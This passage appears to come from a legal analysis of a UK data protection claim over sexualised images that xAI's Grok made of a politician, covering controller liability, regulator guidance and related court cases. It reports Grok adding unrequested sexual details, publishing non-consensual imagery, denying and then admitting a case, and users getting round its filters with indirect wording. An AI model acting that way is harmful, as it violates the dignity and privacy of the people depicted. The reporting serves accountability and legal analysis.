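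Grok does not fit that definition neatly, because a user had already asked for a sexualised picture. The researchers accept that users were responsible for their requests. Their argument concerns the difference between the request and the result, because an unrequested addition can make an otherwise lawful picture unlawful. They do not say how often this happened.

They also cite the journalist Jess Weatherbed's August 2025 test, in which Grok produced nude images of Taylor Swift. Weatherbed's prompt asked only for Swift "celebrating Coachella with the boys", but she had used spicy mode, which also indicated what she wanted. Berger Montague alleges that this mode almost always showed women naked from the waist up, and quotes an xAI employee who said at its launch that it "can do nudity". Oregon and Virginia allege in lawsuits filed in November that the company built the mode to produce nudity,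 according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). Nudity therefore seems to have been an intended result of spicy mode, but no public evidence shows that Grok's account on X used the same mode for the images of Asato.

In another example, from tests Reuters reporters ran in January, a reporter got Grok to put a male colleague in a bikini, then asked for "an even more outrageous pose" to embarrass him. Grok produced two pictures of the man covered in oil, which the quoted request does not mention. The reporter had made clear that the aim was humiliation, so Grok added the oil to carry out an instruction that left the details open. This is closer to SpaceXSI's likely explanation for the lifted skirt in the video of Asato than to abuse that a chatbot starts.

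McGlynn and colleagues attribute Grok's additions to patterns in its data about what people commonly want from pictures of women. Nobody at the company has to choose such a detail for it to appear, but the company does choose the training data. Berger Montague says OpenAI and Google removed sexual material from theirs, and alleges that xAI did not use the standard methods for doing so. If that is right, xAI made unrequested sexual details more likely.

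These examples make Asato's allegation about the video plausible, but they do not prove it.

### How many sexualised images Grok made

*Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026), by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, gives the best-known estimate, three million sexualised images in 11 days. The group took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made from 29 December to 8 January. With the help of AI, it classified 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65%, as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Applying that share to the total gives 3,002,712 images, or about 190 a minute.

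With a random sample that large, chance would typically move the share by less than one percentage point. The definition matters much more. The group counted pictures of anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. Its total includes men, and it did not establish who had consented, so the figure is an estimate of sexualised images, not of non-consensual ones.

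The New York Times used a narrower method and got a lower figure. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They used one AI model to detect women and another to detect sexual content in 525,000 of these images, then checked a selection by hand. They estimated conservatively that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

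Bouchaud's sample is smaller and mostly predates the surge. Google's Gemini model classified 53% of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January as showing people in minimal clothing, and a manual check of 100 images supported the result. About 8,500 different users had requested the images. Public figures appeared in only 6% of them, and about a third of those figures were politicians.

TechSpot reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh found Grok making thousands of undressing images an hour and calculated that 85% of its images were sexualised. Futurism lists her analysis under 7 January and says it covered 24 hours. Her hourly figure is broadly compatible with the Center for Countering Digital Hate's average, which works out at about 11,400 an hour, but a single day in the middle of a craze is a poor guide to a longer period.

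At that rate, nobody at xAI could have approved each picture before it appeared. This supports SpaceXSI to some extent, because the company did not single out Asato. It also means that the only practical way xAI could control the pictures before they appeared was by setting general rules for the system, which applied to every request.

### The restrictions and the tests that followed

xAI had signs of a problem before anyone targeted Asato. By 3 January, Grok's account had posted a message admitting "lapses in safeguards" and promising an urgent fix, according to Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*. The post is weak evidence of what the company knew, because Grok writes such posts automatically. When Dawn's writer asked Grok about the episode a few weeks later, it first denied undressing anyone and then acknowledged a specific case.

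The first restriction came on 8 or 9 January, depending on the source, when X limited Grok's image features to paying users. Berger Montague says Grok's account began answering other users' requests with a link to buy a subscription. Conger and colleagues say the limit significantly reduced the number of images. But it did not apply everywhere, and *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (The Star, 2026) reported that people without subscriptions could still edit images and undress the people in them. Berger Montague cites an estimate that Grok was still making 1,500 sexualised deepfakes an hour on 9 January.

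In mid-January, X said it would no longer let anyone use Grok's account to make pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. About a week later, Conger and colleagues found that the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restriction did not cover Grok's own app or website, where users could still make sexual content privately.

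The most systematic public test is Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February. Nine reporters in the US and the UK gave the chatbot fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other, and asked it to show them in sexualised or humiliating poses. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, which carries the report in full, gives these results:

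| Dates of the test | Requests | Sexualised images produced |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 (82%) |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 (67%) |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first batch, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama declined the same or nearly the same requests every time, which supports Asato's argument that xAI could have built Grok to refuse.

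The lower rate in the second batch may not mean the safeguards had improved. The numbers are small, and xAI did not say whether it had changed anything between the tests. When Grok failed to produce a picture, it often gave no response, showed a generic error or generated a different person. It described the request as inappropriate only seven times.

These tests used the chatbot, not the public account that posted the images of Asato, and Reuters found that the account was no longer producing sexualised images on the same scale. SpaceXSI can therefore argue that it fixed the account that caused the harm she complains of, though she wants an order covering everything Grok can generate. Berger Montague, which had no reason to favour xAI, accepted in January that the new policy had limited such images in the UK, but one of the reporters who got them from the chatbot was based in London.

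The results are also relevant to the company's claim that people had to work hard to defeat its safeguards. According to Silverman, the company said in November that its protections were "designed to refuse any request to generate explicit images" of real people. The Reuters reporters said outright that the subjects did not consent, and usually got the picture anyway. But they did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, so the company could say that the results were not "explicit". A bikini picture of Asato might not count as explicit either, in which case the safeguard SpaceXSI describes might not prevent another one.

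Wired checked again in June and found that Grok still hosted such material, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026), a summary in Ukrainian, says that Wired found dozens of images and videos, some photorealistic, and that the American congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was among the people depicted. Users had got round the restrictions by describing what they wanted indirectly, which fits SpaceXSI's account better than the Reuters tests do. Some of the material became unavailable after Wired contacted the company.

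Wired's investigation shows that the restrictions could still fail five months later, but not how often, because it was a search for examples. No later test with success rates seems to be public, so there is little evidence of how well Grok's safeguards work now.

### Who controls what in the picture

A user controls who is in the picture, which photograph Grok starts from, and what the picture is broadly about. They can also specify as much detail as they like and keep asking until they get something they want. Without users, there would have been no sexualised images of Asato. SpaceXSI's argument is sound on these points.

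The company controls the system that turns the request into a picture. It chose the training data, wrote the system prompt, decided whether a language model rewrote requests, and set the filters. It also chose to have Grok publish the results, though X ran the platform. The two companies showed their practical control in January, when their new restrictions stopped most bikini pictures on Grok's public account, even when users asked for them.

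Image models involve an element of chance, so the same prompt can produce many different pictures, and neither the user nor the company chooses the exact result. According to xAI's 2025 guide, developers could request up to ten pictures at once. The company can still make a certain kind of picture more or less likely, even if it can't predict the next one. A user can do this too by writing a more precise prompt, but only for their own request.

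Users probably specified more of the content in some pictures of Asato than in others. A user almost certainly asked for the quintuplets, because a model is unlikely to add such a specific detail by chance. A user probably asked for the swastika too, since Futurism reports that a trend for putting women in swastika bikinis had begun by 7 January. The exaggerated breasts are harder to attribute, because a user may have requested them, but Grok also reportedly added sexual details of that kind by itself.

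Videos leave more for the software to fill in, because a short instruction can produce several seconds of footage and the model has to generate everyone's movements. The lifted skirt in the chloroform video could easily have been a detail the model added, even if nobody at the company intended it.

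## Does not writing the prompts free the company from data protection duties?

SpaceXSI probably has data protection duties even though it did not write the prompts. A company can be a controller without choosing what its users type, because the legal test is who decides why and how to process someone's data. The users who targeted Asato may be controllers too, but that would not remove SpaceXSI's responsibility. The company's argument is strongest for the generation of each picture, when its software was carrying out a request, and weakest for Grok's design. There is no English ruling on generative AI to rely on, so both sides will have to argue from cases about older services such as search engines and classified advertisements.

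### Is a fake picture personal data?

The original photographs of Asato were personal data, and fetching and altering them was processing. That may be enough for her claim, whether or not the finished pictures are also personal data.

The finished pictures are almost certainly personal data too. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant's exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that information relates to someone if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. It also held that opinions count as well as facts. The pictures show Asato's face, and users asked for them because of who she is.

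False information about a person can still be personal data. People have a legal right to make controllers correct inaccurate data about them, and that right would be pointless if it didn't cover false information. This counts against one argument SpaceXSI could argue, that an absurd picture of Asato contains no information about her.

Regulators seem to agree. The ICO counts "the creation or use of synthetic or manipulated imagery involving real individuals" as high-risk processing. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) described the Grok images as containing or involving personal data when it announced its own inquiry into X. These are working positions rather than rulings, but an English judge would be unlikely to take a narrower view.

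### Does invented data have to be accurate?

The accuracy principle helps Asato less. The Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". Read literally, this definition covers every fake picture of her, but the ICO thinks how accurate a model must be depends on what people use it for. *ICO's third consultation on generative AI*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, gives the examples of a model that summarises customer complaints, which must be accurate, and one that invents storylines involving real people, which does not necessarily have to be.

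SpaceXSI can therefore argue that Grok was producing fiction and that nobody took the quintuplets for fact. This argument is stronger on accuracy than as a privacy defence, because accuracy depends on what the data conveys. It is weaker for the bikini picture, which is more believable.

Even if the company wins on accuracy, it still had to process her data lawfully and fairly.

### What a controller has to determine

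The UK GDPR defines a controller as whoever, "alone or jointly with others, determines the purposes and means of the processing". SpaceXSI also uses the verb "determine", but applies it to the content of users' prompts.

The people who tagged Grok decided what each picture should show. But the purposes and means of the processing also include what the image tool is for, whose photographs it accepts, which requests it refuses and where it sends the results, and the users decided none of these.

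The company still has a reasonable point, because a prompt can express a purpose. A user who asked for a degrading picture of Asato had a reason for using her photograph, and it may have been one that nobody at xAI shared. But the company had its own purpose, presumably to attract users by offering image editing. The words "jointly with others" mean that the user and the company can both be controllers. To avoid being a controller, SpaceXSI has to show that its own decisions were not about purposes and means, or that it was only a processor.

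A processor has to follow the controller's instructions but can make some practical decisions. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* gives the choice of hardware and security arrangements as examples. But under Article 28 of the UK GDPR, a processor that starts to determine the purposes and means of processing becomes a controller for that processing. If Grok made the chloroform video more sexual than the user had asked, that would be hard to describe as a practical decision like the choice of hardware.

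### The European cases on shared control

In *Google Spain* (2014), a Spanish man wanted Google to stop showing links to old newspaper notices about his debts when people searched for his name. Google had not written the notices and did not control the newspaper's website. The Court of Justice still held that Google was a controller for its own work of finding, indexing and displaying the information. The links appeared only after somebody typed the man's name, so a company can be a controller even when its system is responding to what a user types.

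*Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018) concerned a German education company that ran a Facebook page. Facebook collected data about the page's visitors and gave the company statistics. The court treated Facebook as the main controller. The dispute was about whether the company was also a controller, and the court held that it was because it had helped set the criteria for the statistics, even though it never saw the underlying data. The court added that merely using a social network does not make someone a joint controller, and that joint controllers may bear different degrees of responsibility.

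If a judge applied that reasoning to Grok, users' choices could make them controllers, but the company that built and ran the system would remain one too.

*Fashion ID* (2019) helps SpaceXSI more. An online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data to Facebook. The court held that the shop was jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with it afterwards. A judge therefore has to consider each stage separately, and SpaceXSI's control over Grok's training would not automatically make it a controller when a user later asked for a picture. But unlike the shop, which handed the data to Facebook, SpaceXSI also ran the later stages.

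The closest case is *Russmedia*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided in December 2025. An unknown user of a Romanian advertising website had falsely advertised a woman's sexual services, including her photographs and contact details, and she sued the website's operator for compensation (Wahl, 2026, *ECJ Strengthened Data Protection on Online Marketplaces*). The court held that the operator was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, although a user had placed it (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025).

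The operator had published the advertisement for its own commercial purposes and had decided how advertisements appeared on the site. The court held that the operator could not avoid responsibility by saying it had not determined the advertisement's content. According to the Austrian law firm E+H, the court considered that argument incompatible with the law's broad concept of a controller. SpaceXSI makes a very similar argument about prompts. The Romanian company arguably had a better excuse, because it had only published an advertisement that a user supplied whole, whereas Grok made the pictures.

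EU Law Analysis' *Image rights and false claims* (2025) notes that some commentators see the ruling as reshaping the duties of online companies, while others question whether it extends to different services. The judges relied partly on the website's terms, which let it reuse and pass on advertisements. SpaceXSI could argue that it reserved no comparable right over the pictures of Asato, if its own contracts and those of X support that.

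Since Brexit, the cases do not all bind UK courts equally. The High Court generally still has to follow *Google Spain*, *Wirtschaftsakademie* and *Fashion ID*, because they were decided before EU law stopped applying in the UK at the end of 2020. The Court of Appeal and the Supreme Court can depart from them. *Russmedia* was decided later, so a judge may take it into account but does not have to follow it. Without it, Asato would still have good authority that several parties can be controllers, but she would lose the ruling that most directly rejects the company's argument.

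### The regulator's guidance on generative AI

In August 2024, the ICO set out its views on who counts as a data controller in generative AI. It looks first at how much influence each party actually has over the processing, not at what a contract calls them. It gives most weight to "overarching" decisions about the nature, scope, context and purpose of the processing, such as which kinds of data to use and where to get them.

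The ICO's guidance suggests that SpaceXSI was a controller for much of what happened. The ICO says that a developer that builds a model and deploys it in its own consumer chatbot will be a controller for a lot of the processing at both stages. In one worked example, it classes an imaginary company as sole controller at all four steps: collecting training data, building a model, refining it and putting it into the company's own consumer product.

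But the example does not cover a member of the public using the finished product on someone else's photograph, which is the situation in Asato's case. Since "a lot of the processing" is not all of it, SpaceXSI could also argue that the pictures of her are not included.

Much of the guidance instead covers businesses that use another company's model. In those cases, the ICO thinks developers of closed models, which customers cannot inspect or change, are unlikely to be mere processors. The developers choose the training data, the model's structure and its safeguards, and those choices partly determine how the model will later handle data. The same reasoning seems to apply more strongly when someone tags Grok on X, because that person has less control than a business customer.

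Technology companies disagreed. According to the ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain*, developers accepted that they were controllers while building their models, but generally said they had too little influence over later use to be more than processors at that stage. Others warned that joint control would make responsibilities less clear. CIPL (2024), a think tank that works with industry, cautioned against assuming joint control by default for closed models.

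The ICO kept its position in December 2024. It had received only 16 responses on this question, so the responses are a better guide to the competing arguments than to how many organisations support each side. The Association of British Investigators has suggested that providers of new technology may find it harder to call themselves processors when the effects on individuals are profound.

None of this binds the High Court. The original document describes itself as "emerging thinking", and a judge could decide that the ICO has interpreted joint control too broadly.

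### Training the model

SpaceXSI would struggle to deny that it was the controller when it trained Grok's image model on personal data, because users' prompts did not determine which photographs the company collected.

A better answer is that training had little to do with what happened to Asato. There is no public evidence that the training data included her photographs. An image model can put a woman in a bikini without having been trained on pictures of her, because the user supplies the photograph. Even if the company had unlawfully trained on pictures of her, she would have to show that the training caused the distress she wants compensation for.

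Article 25 imposes duties on controllers when they decide how personal data will be processed. The company could also argue that writing a system prompt or removing a filter does not itself process anyone's data. That may be true, but those decisions determined how Grok would later process people's photographs, so they are the kind that Article 25 covers.

### Fetching the photograph

The company's best argument is that users chose the picture Grok worked from, so its software was like an assistant opening a file that a client had sent. The ICO treats choosing the source of data as an important decision, and here the user seems to have made it.

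However, xAI decided that people could use any photograph in an X thread and that Grok would not check whose it was. *Google Spain* suggests that a company can be responsible for retrieving material that others have already made public. One of the admissions Asato describes may mean that Grok also searched for pictures of her on its own. If it did, the comparison with a client's file would fail.

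SpaceXSI might rely on a later ruling about search engines. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice accepted that the restrictions on sensitive data apply to Google, but only when someone asks it to review a link. The company could argue that it likewise had no duty to act until Asato complained. The argument would fit Grok poorly, because Grok made new images rather than linking to existing pages. It would also help little with images made after she had posted that she did not consent.

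### Generating the image

The argument that the company was a processor deserves the most attention at this stage. On a photo-editing website, customers choose a picture and an effect, such as a blurred background, and the website applies it. Most lawyers would probably call the website a processor for that task, even though it wrote the software and runs the servers. SpaceXSI can argue that Grok did the same thing with a wider range of effects.

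The comparison fits a precise request that Grok followed closely. If a user asked for Asato in a kitchen, pregnant with quintuplets, and Grok added nothing important, the user decided what the picture would show. A court could find that the company was a processor for that picture, or a joint controller with a minor share of the responsibility.

The comparison with a background-blurring website is much weaker where the software supplied the offending detail, because such a website does not determine how much of a woman's body to show. If the company added graphic details to requests, as Asato says it admits in the statement Claims Journal quoted, it did more than carry out instructions.

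Article 28 also raises a practical objection, because it requires a contract between controller and processor under which the processor acts on documented instructions. A public post saying "put her in a bikini" is an instruction of sorts, but SpaceXSI's own terms exclude Grok on X, so it is unclear what contract would have made the company its users' processor. Roles depend on the facts, so the lack of a contract would not settle the matter, but it would suggest that nobody involved saw the company as a processor.

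Being classed as a processor would help the company a great deal, because a processor owes compensation only if it breaches the duties that apply specifically to processors or acts outside the controller's lawful instructions.

### Publishing the result

SpaceXSI could argue that users chose to make their requests in public, and that X, a separate company, published the replies. X may well have been a controller too. But *Russmedia* concerned publication, and the court held the publisher responsible for personal data that a stranger had given it. If Asato is right that SpaceXSI controls the Grok account, the company made the pictures and decided to send them to an audience.

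The Romanian operator also tried to rely on the EU rules that protect companies hosting other people's material, but the court refused. The law firm Reed Smith says this effectively narrows that protection. A British judge is free to disagree, but SpaceXSI would still have difficulty presenting itself as a host, because a picture that Grok generates is not simply material a user uploaded.

*Fashion ID* may limit the company's responsibility for how others later used the images. If another user saved a picture of Asato and posted it on a different website, SpaceXSI did not decide why or how that person used it. When the court assesses damages, Asato could still argue that such copying was a foreseeable result of the original publication.

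If both companies were controllers, dividing responsibility between them would not necessarily reduce what Asato could recover. Under Article 82, each controller responsible for the same damage is liable for all of it and can claim a share back from the others. A controller avoids liability only if it proves that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event that caused the damage.

### Could the user be the only controller?

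The case for blaming users alone is that responsibility should lie with whoever uses a tool rather than with its maker. A company that makes word processors is not the data controller for every letter its customers write. The ICO accepts that a developer may have no role in later processing if it only produced a tool that others then use. In a different context, Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a business using AI to make decisions about people is responsible under the rules on automated decisions, whoever built the system.

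Those examples depend on the user being able to take over the task. A firm that uses AI to screen job applications can test the software, change its settings or stop using it. Someone who tagged Grok controlled the request but had very little control over the processing. They could not inspect Grok's filters or see the picture before it was published, and the processing ran on xAI's own servers.

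Treating the user as sole controller would also leave gaps in protection. The UK GDPR does not apply to an individual's "purely personal or household activity", such as keeping an address book. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the Court of Justice held that this exemption did not cover a Swedish woman who had put information about her colleagues on a public website, so it probably would not cover the people who had Grok post pictures of Asato on X. But someone who made a picture in Grok's app and showed it to nobody might be exempt.

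SpaceXSI could not itself rely on such a user's exemption. The regulation's introductory notes, known as recitals, state that the regulation still applies to controllers or processors that provide the means for personal or household processing. This matters because the wider order Asato wants would also cover pictures people make privately.

### Sexual content as sensitive data

Asato relies on Article 9, which protects sensitive data. *Russmedia* weakens the objection that the pictures reveal nothing true about her. E+H reports that data does not have to be true to count as sensitive, and that false claims about sexual behaviour or services still concern a person's sex life.

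SpaceXSI can argue that the case differs from Asato's. The advertisement contained a claim about the woman, and readers could have believed it and telephoned her. A picture of Asato with exaggerated breasts is not clearly a claim about her sex life. Asato has a better argument about the chloroform video because it depicts a sexual assault.

The ruling could also bring the invented pregnancy and the swastika under Article 9, though a judge might hesitate to go that far. If Article 9 does apply, few of its exceptions could help the company. Asato gave no explicit consent, and the exception for data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves might cover her Labour Party membership but not an invented assault.

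Training raises a separate problem. Large collections of web data are likely to contain sensitive information, but no Article 9 exception fits model development neatly, according to Jameson's *Mind the gap*, a comparison of British and EU guidance from October 2026. Draft EU guidelines would excuse accidental collection in some cases, but the developer would have to show, among other things, that the processing resembled a search engine's and that it had taken steps to stop the information from spreading.

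Those guidelines have no force in Britain, and Jameson notes that the UK regulator treats sensitive data differently. They would do little to help the company over the pictures of Asato anyway, because Grok created sexual material about her at a user's request and published it, rather than finding material that already existed.

### What Article 25 would require in practice

The argument about prompts seems least convincing for Article 25, which imposes a duty about system design. Only the company could change how Grok worked, so it would make no sense to place that duty on someone typing a one-line request.

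*Russmedia* shows how demanding the duty can be. According to an article on the legal site Mondaq, a platform handling sensitive data must design its service to prevent unlawful publication and take strong security measures against copying. *CJEU Case C-492/23*, from the EU's fundamental rights agency, sets out the question before the court: whether the operator had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication, check whether the advertiser was the person described, and refuse to publish if not. The court held that it did, though the operator could publish if the advertiser showed that the person had explicitly consented or that another exception applied.

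For Grok, that might mean blocking sexual edits of a real person's photograph unless the company knew the person had agreed. Checking identity millions of times would be burdensome, but the company could avoid this by refusing every such request, as rival chatbots usually did when Reuters tested them.

SpaceXSI's best reply is that Article 25 requires "appropriate" safeguards, not perfect ones. Filters sometimes fail, and a determined user can describe a forbidden picture indirectly. The Court of Justice similarly held, in a 2023 case about hackers who stole data from the Bulgarian tax authority, that a breach does not by itself prove the safeguards were inadequate. But it also held that the controller must prove they were appropriate. That case was about security rather than design and does not bind British courts, but the UK GDPR likewise requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance.

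Asato would therefore not have to show that a better filter would have stopped every picture. If the requests about her were simple and undisguised, SpaceXSI would have to explain why its safeguards missed them. Its evidence on what it tested before launch and what it knew by 11 January would matter more than who wrote the prompts.

Asato would still have to show that the poor design caused her distress. That should be fairly easy for a picture that an ordinary safeguard would have blocked. It would be harder for the kitchen picture, because a company could reasonably choose not to block unflattering pictures of politicians.

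### Does British law reach a company in America?

The UK GDPR can apply to an American company even if all its staff and servers are in the United States. It covers a foreign company that offers goods or services to people in the UK, or monitors their behaviour there, if the company processes their personal data in connection with either activity. Arnold & Porter confirms that the company needs no presence in the UK.

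Grok was available in the UK, and SpaceXSI has extra contract terms for UK residents. It has also filed a defence, and nothing public suggests that it disputes the court's power to hear the case. SpaceXSI could still contest whether the UK GDPR covers each stage of the processing, which is a separate issue.

The company might argue that Asato was not its customer. The regulation refers to offering services to "such data subjects", meaning people in the UK whose data the company processes, and she was not the one asking Grok for pictures. But the phrase more naturally describes people in the UK generally. Otherwise, a foreign company could sell British users a service for abusing other British people and have no duties to the victims under the regulation.

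A ruling on Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, shows that judges may read these rules broadly. Clearview had collected billions of photographs from the internet, including some of people in the UK, and let foreign police forces search them. The ICO fined it more than £7.5 million in 2022, but a tribunal decided that the regulator had no power to do so. In October 2025, the Upper Tribunal reversed that decision. It held that Clearview's processing related to monitoring people's behaviour, even though its clients did the monitoring, and sent the rest of the appeal back to the lower tribunal.

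The ruling does not bind the High Court, and Asato's case is about making pictures rather than tracking people. The ruling helps her mainly because the judges interpreted broadly when processing "relates to" an activity covered by the regulation. Generating a picture for a user in the UK clearly relates to offering the service there. If the user was abroad, Asato would have to rely on Grok being offered in the UK more generally, and SpaceXSI could argue more strongly that the request had nothing to do with its British service.

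It is less clear whether UK data protection law covers the training of Grok. SpaceXSI could argue that it built one model in America for the whole world, and that using an English MP's photograph to train it was too remote from any service it later offered in the UK. Asato could reply that a company cannot offer Grok without first training it. She does not need to win that point for her complaint about the January pictures, but she may need to for her request to keep her data out of future training.

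## How other courts, regulators and Parliament have treated the user-control argument

Courts have mostly rejected the argument that users alone are responsible for AI output. A Dutch judge did so in a case against xAI in March 2026, and the High Court in London rejected a similar argument from another AI developer in November 2025. Neither ruling settles Asato's claim, because the Dutch judge left liability open and the English case was about trade marks. SpaceXSI has won some early rulings in the United States, but they do not decide who is responsible.

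### The Dutch order against Grok

Offlimits, a Dutch foundation that combats online sexual abuse, wrote to xAI and two X companies on 4 February 2026, demanding that they stop Grok from undressing people without their consent and from generating child sexual abuse material. When they did not comply, it asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order. In Dutch summary proceedings, a judge can act within weeks on a claim that looks sound, without a full trial.

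The foundation Offlimits kept its requests narrow so that the court could easily grant them. Its *Summons in Summary Proceedings* (2026) sought neither damages nor the worldwide removal of existing images. Its lawyers argued that xAI and X were controllers because they had designed the model, decided which requests and results to allow, built "spicy mode" and put Grok on X. They also cited *Russmedia*, in which the EU's top court held that a website operator was a controller of an advertisement that a user had placed.

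Two documents quoted in the summons could also matter in Asato's London case. One is xAI's privacy policy for Europe, which covers the UK and states that X.AI LLC "is the controller of your personal information". Asato could present this as the defendant's own description of its role. SpaceXSI could answer that "your" refers to people who use Grok, and that she is complaining about what other people did with Grok.

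The other document is X's terms of service, which give X a broad licence to use and publish whatever users "create" or "generate" there. The judges in *Russmedia* relied partly on similar terms, which makes that case harder to distinguish from Asato's. But X holds the licence, and she is not suing X. xAI's terms also gave it a permanent licence over users' content, though those terms may not have applied to Grok on X.

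On 6 March, the companies' lawyers wrote that they "categorically reject" any suggestion that Grok allowed non-consensual intimate images. They said strict safeguards had applied worldwide since at least 20 January. Three days later, Offlimits gave Grok a photograph of a real man and Grok, without checking whether he had consented, produced a video of him undressing.

The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), dated 26 March, granted the bans. The companies had said both that their safeguards made child abuse material impossible to generate and that no safeguard could be 100% effective. They also reported that Grok refused the foundation's prompts when they retried them, but the judge still doubted that the safeguards worked.

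The companies argued that the user makes the picture and "uses Grok as a tool". The judge replied that a company can dispute liability and still be subject to an injunction. Because xAI controlled what Grok could do, it was "the appropriate party to prevent" unlawful images. The judge therefore made the order without deciding whether the companies were liable alongside their users.

The Dutch ruling helps Asato, but the judge did not find that xAI must compensate the people depicted. The judge held that images of non-consensual nudity breach the EU's data protection law, and found it plausible that the companies were unlawfully contributing to online abuse, but did not determine who was the controller at each stage of making a picture. The judge mentioned the companies' status as controllers only when explaining why a Dutch court could hear the case, and relied there on their privacy policies.

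xAI, X Corp. and X's Irish company each face a penalty of €100,000 for every day they disobey the order, up to €10 million per company. These penalties are for future breaches and do not compensate anyone for the January images. The judge also barred the X companies from offering Grok on the platform while xAI is in breach.

The order's ban on undressing covers people who live in the Netherlands. Offlimits (2026) argued that xAI could no longer offer the function anywhere, because Grok does not check where the person in a photograph lives. The order does not go that far, though that may be its practical effect, and Asato could not enforce it. There seem to be no public reports of an appeal, though the companies may have filed one.

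An English judge does not have to follow the Amsterdam ruling, but it concerns the same company and very similar data protection law. It also records that in March, despite the company's assurances, Grok could still make a video undressing a real man. The Amsterdam judge treated the video as a breach of his privacy without asking whether anyone would think it was real. This helps Asato only a little with the fiction argument, because the companies do not seem to have raised it in Amsterdam.

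A London court would find it harder to grant an order while leaving liability open, as the judge did, because it can make a compliance order only if data protection law has been breached.

### Getty Images and the unwanted watermarks

The closest English ruling on responsibility for AI output comes from a dispute between Getty Images, a photo agency, and Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Some of the pictures people generated with it carried versions of Getty's watermarks. The High Court had to decide whether Stability had used Getty's trade marks or had only supplied a tool to people who did.

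Existing law gave Stability a respectable argument in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025). Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, in the High Court of England and Wales, explained that to infringe a trade mark, a defendant must have actively done something and had direct or indirect control over the mark's use. A company that merely creates the technical conditions for someone else's use is not responsible, even if it is paid. For example, eBay does not infringe a trade mark when a seller lists counterfeit goods on its site.

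Stability argued that users had complete control over what the model generated, according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Getty Images v Stability AI*. The judge disagreed because Stability had trained the model, written the code that users downloaded, and been responsible for the model's weights, the numerical values that determine how it behaves. Stability also controlled the training data, which included pictures with visible watermarks, and users could not control whether the model had learned to reproduce the watermarks.

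The judge rejected the suggestion that even users who had downloaded the model and run it on their own computers would consider themselves "entirely responsible" for its output. People who tagged Grok had less control, because the company's system generated and posted the result.

The ruling is most useful to Asato for details that no user requested. People do not usually want a watermark on their pictures, and it appeared because of how Stability had trained the model. If Grok added the lifted skirt to the chloroform video without being asked, SpaceXSI is in a similar position to Stability. The bikini picture is different because a user probably asked for the bikini.

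Managing IP's *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that the judge left room to hold users responsible if they deliberately seek infringing output. SpaceXSI could rely on this because the people who targeted Asato knew what they wanted. But that would not necessarily clear the company under the UK GDPR, which allows a user and a company to be joint controllers.

Stability won on other points. Getty dropped its main copyright claims at the end of the trial, and the judge dismissed a further claim that the model was an "infringing copy". In a second judgment, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court of England and Wales gave Getty permission to appeal on that claim but refused Stability permission to appeal on trade marks. Stability's three main grounds concerned its activity in the UK and how consumers would see the watermarks,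 so they did not directly challenge the judge's finding about control.

Another High Court judge would normally take the reasoning seriously but could distinguish the case, because "using" a trade mark is a different legal concept from determining how to process personal data. The watermarks also came from Stability's training data, whereas users directed Grok to Asato's photograph.

A week after the *Getty* judgment, the Munich Regional Court found OpenAI legally responsible in a copyright case over song lyrics, according to Managing IP. The case was brought by GEMA, a German music rights organisation. The ruling suggests that holding an AI developer responsible, as the court did in *Getty*, is not peculiar to English trade mark law, but a German copyright ruling carries little weight in an English privacy claim.

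### Lawsuits by people depicted in Grok's images

In the United States, people whose images Grok altered have sued xAI, but the main rulings concern where and how their cases should proceed. The case most like Asato's is the proposed class action that Berger Montague filed in California in January. In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. The complaint alleges that xAI knew its technology could endanger women and girls but failed to add safeguards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026).

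By the summer, there were four plaintiffs. Three had posted photographs of themselves on X in early January and say Grok soon produced altered versions. One of them, a woman in Ohio, says Grok publicly posted at least six. The fourth was not an X user and alleges that a relative used Grok to alter childhood photographs of her.

KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI asked the judge to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and to move it to Texas. X's terms require users to sue in Texas, and xAI said the three X users had accepted those terms by clicking "Got it" on a notice and continuing to use their accounts. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had not shown which sign-up screen each person saw.

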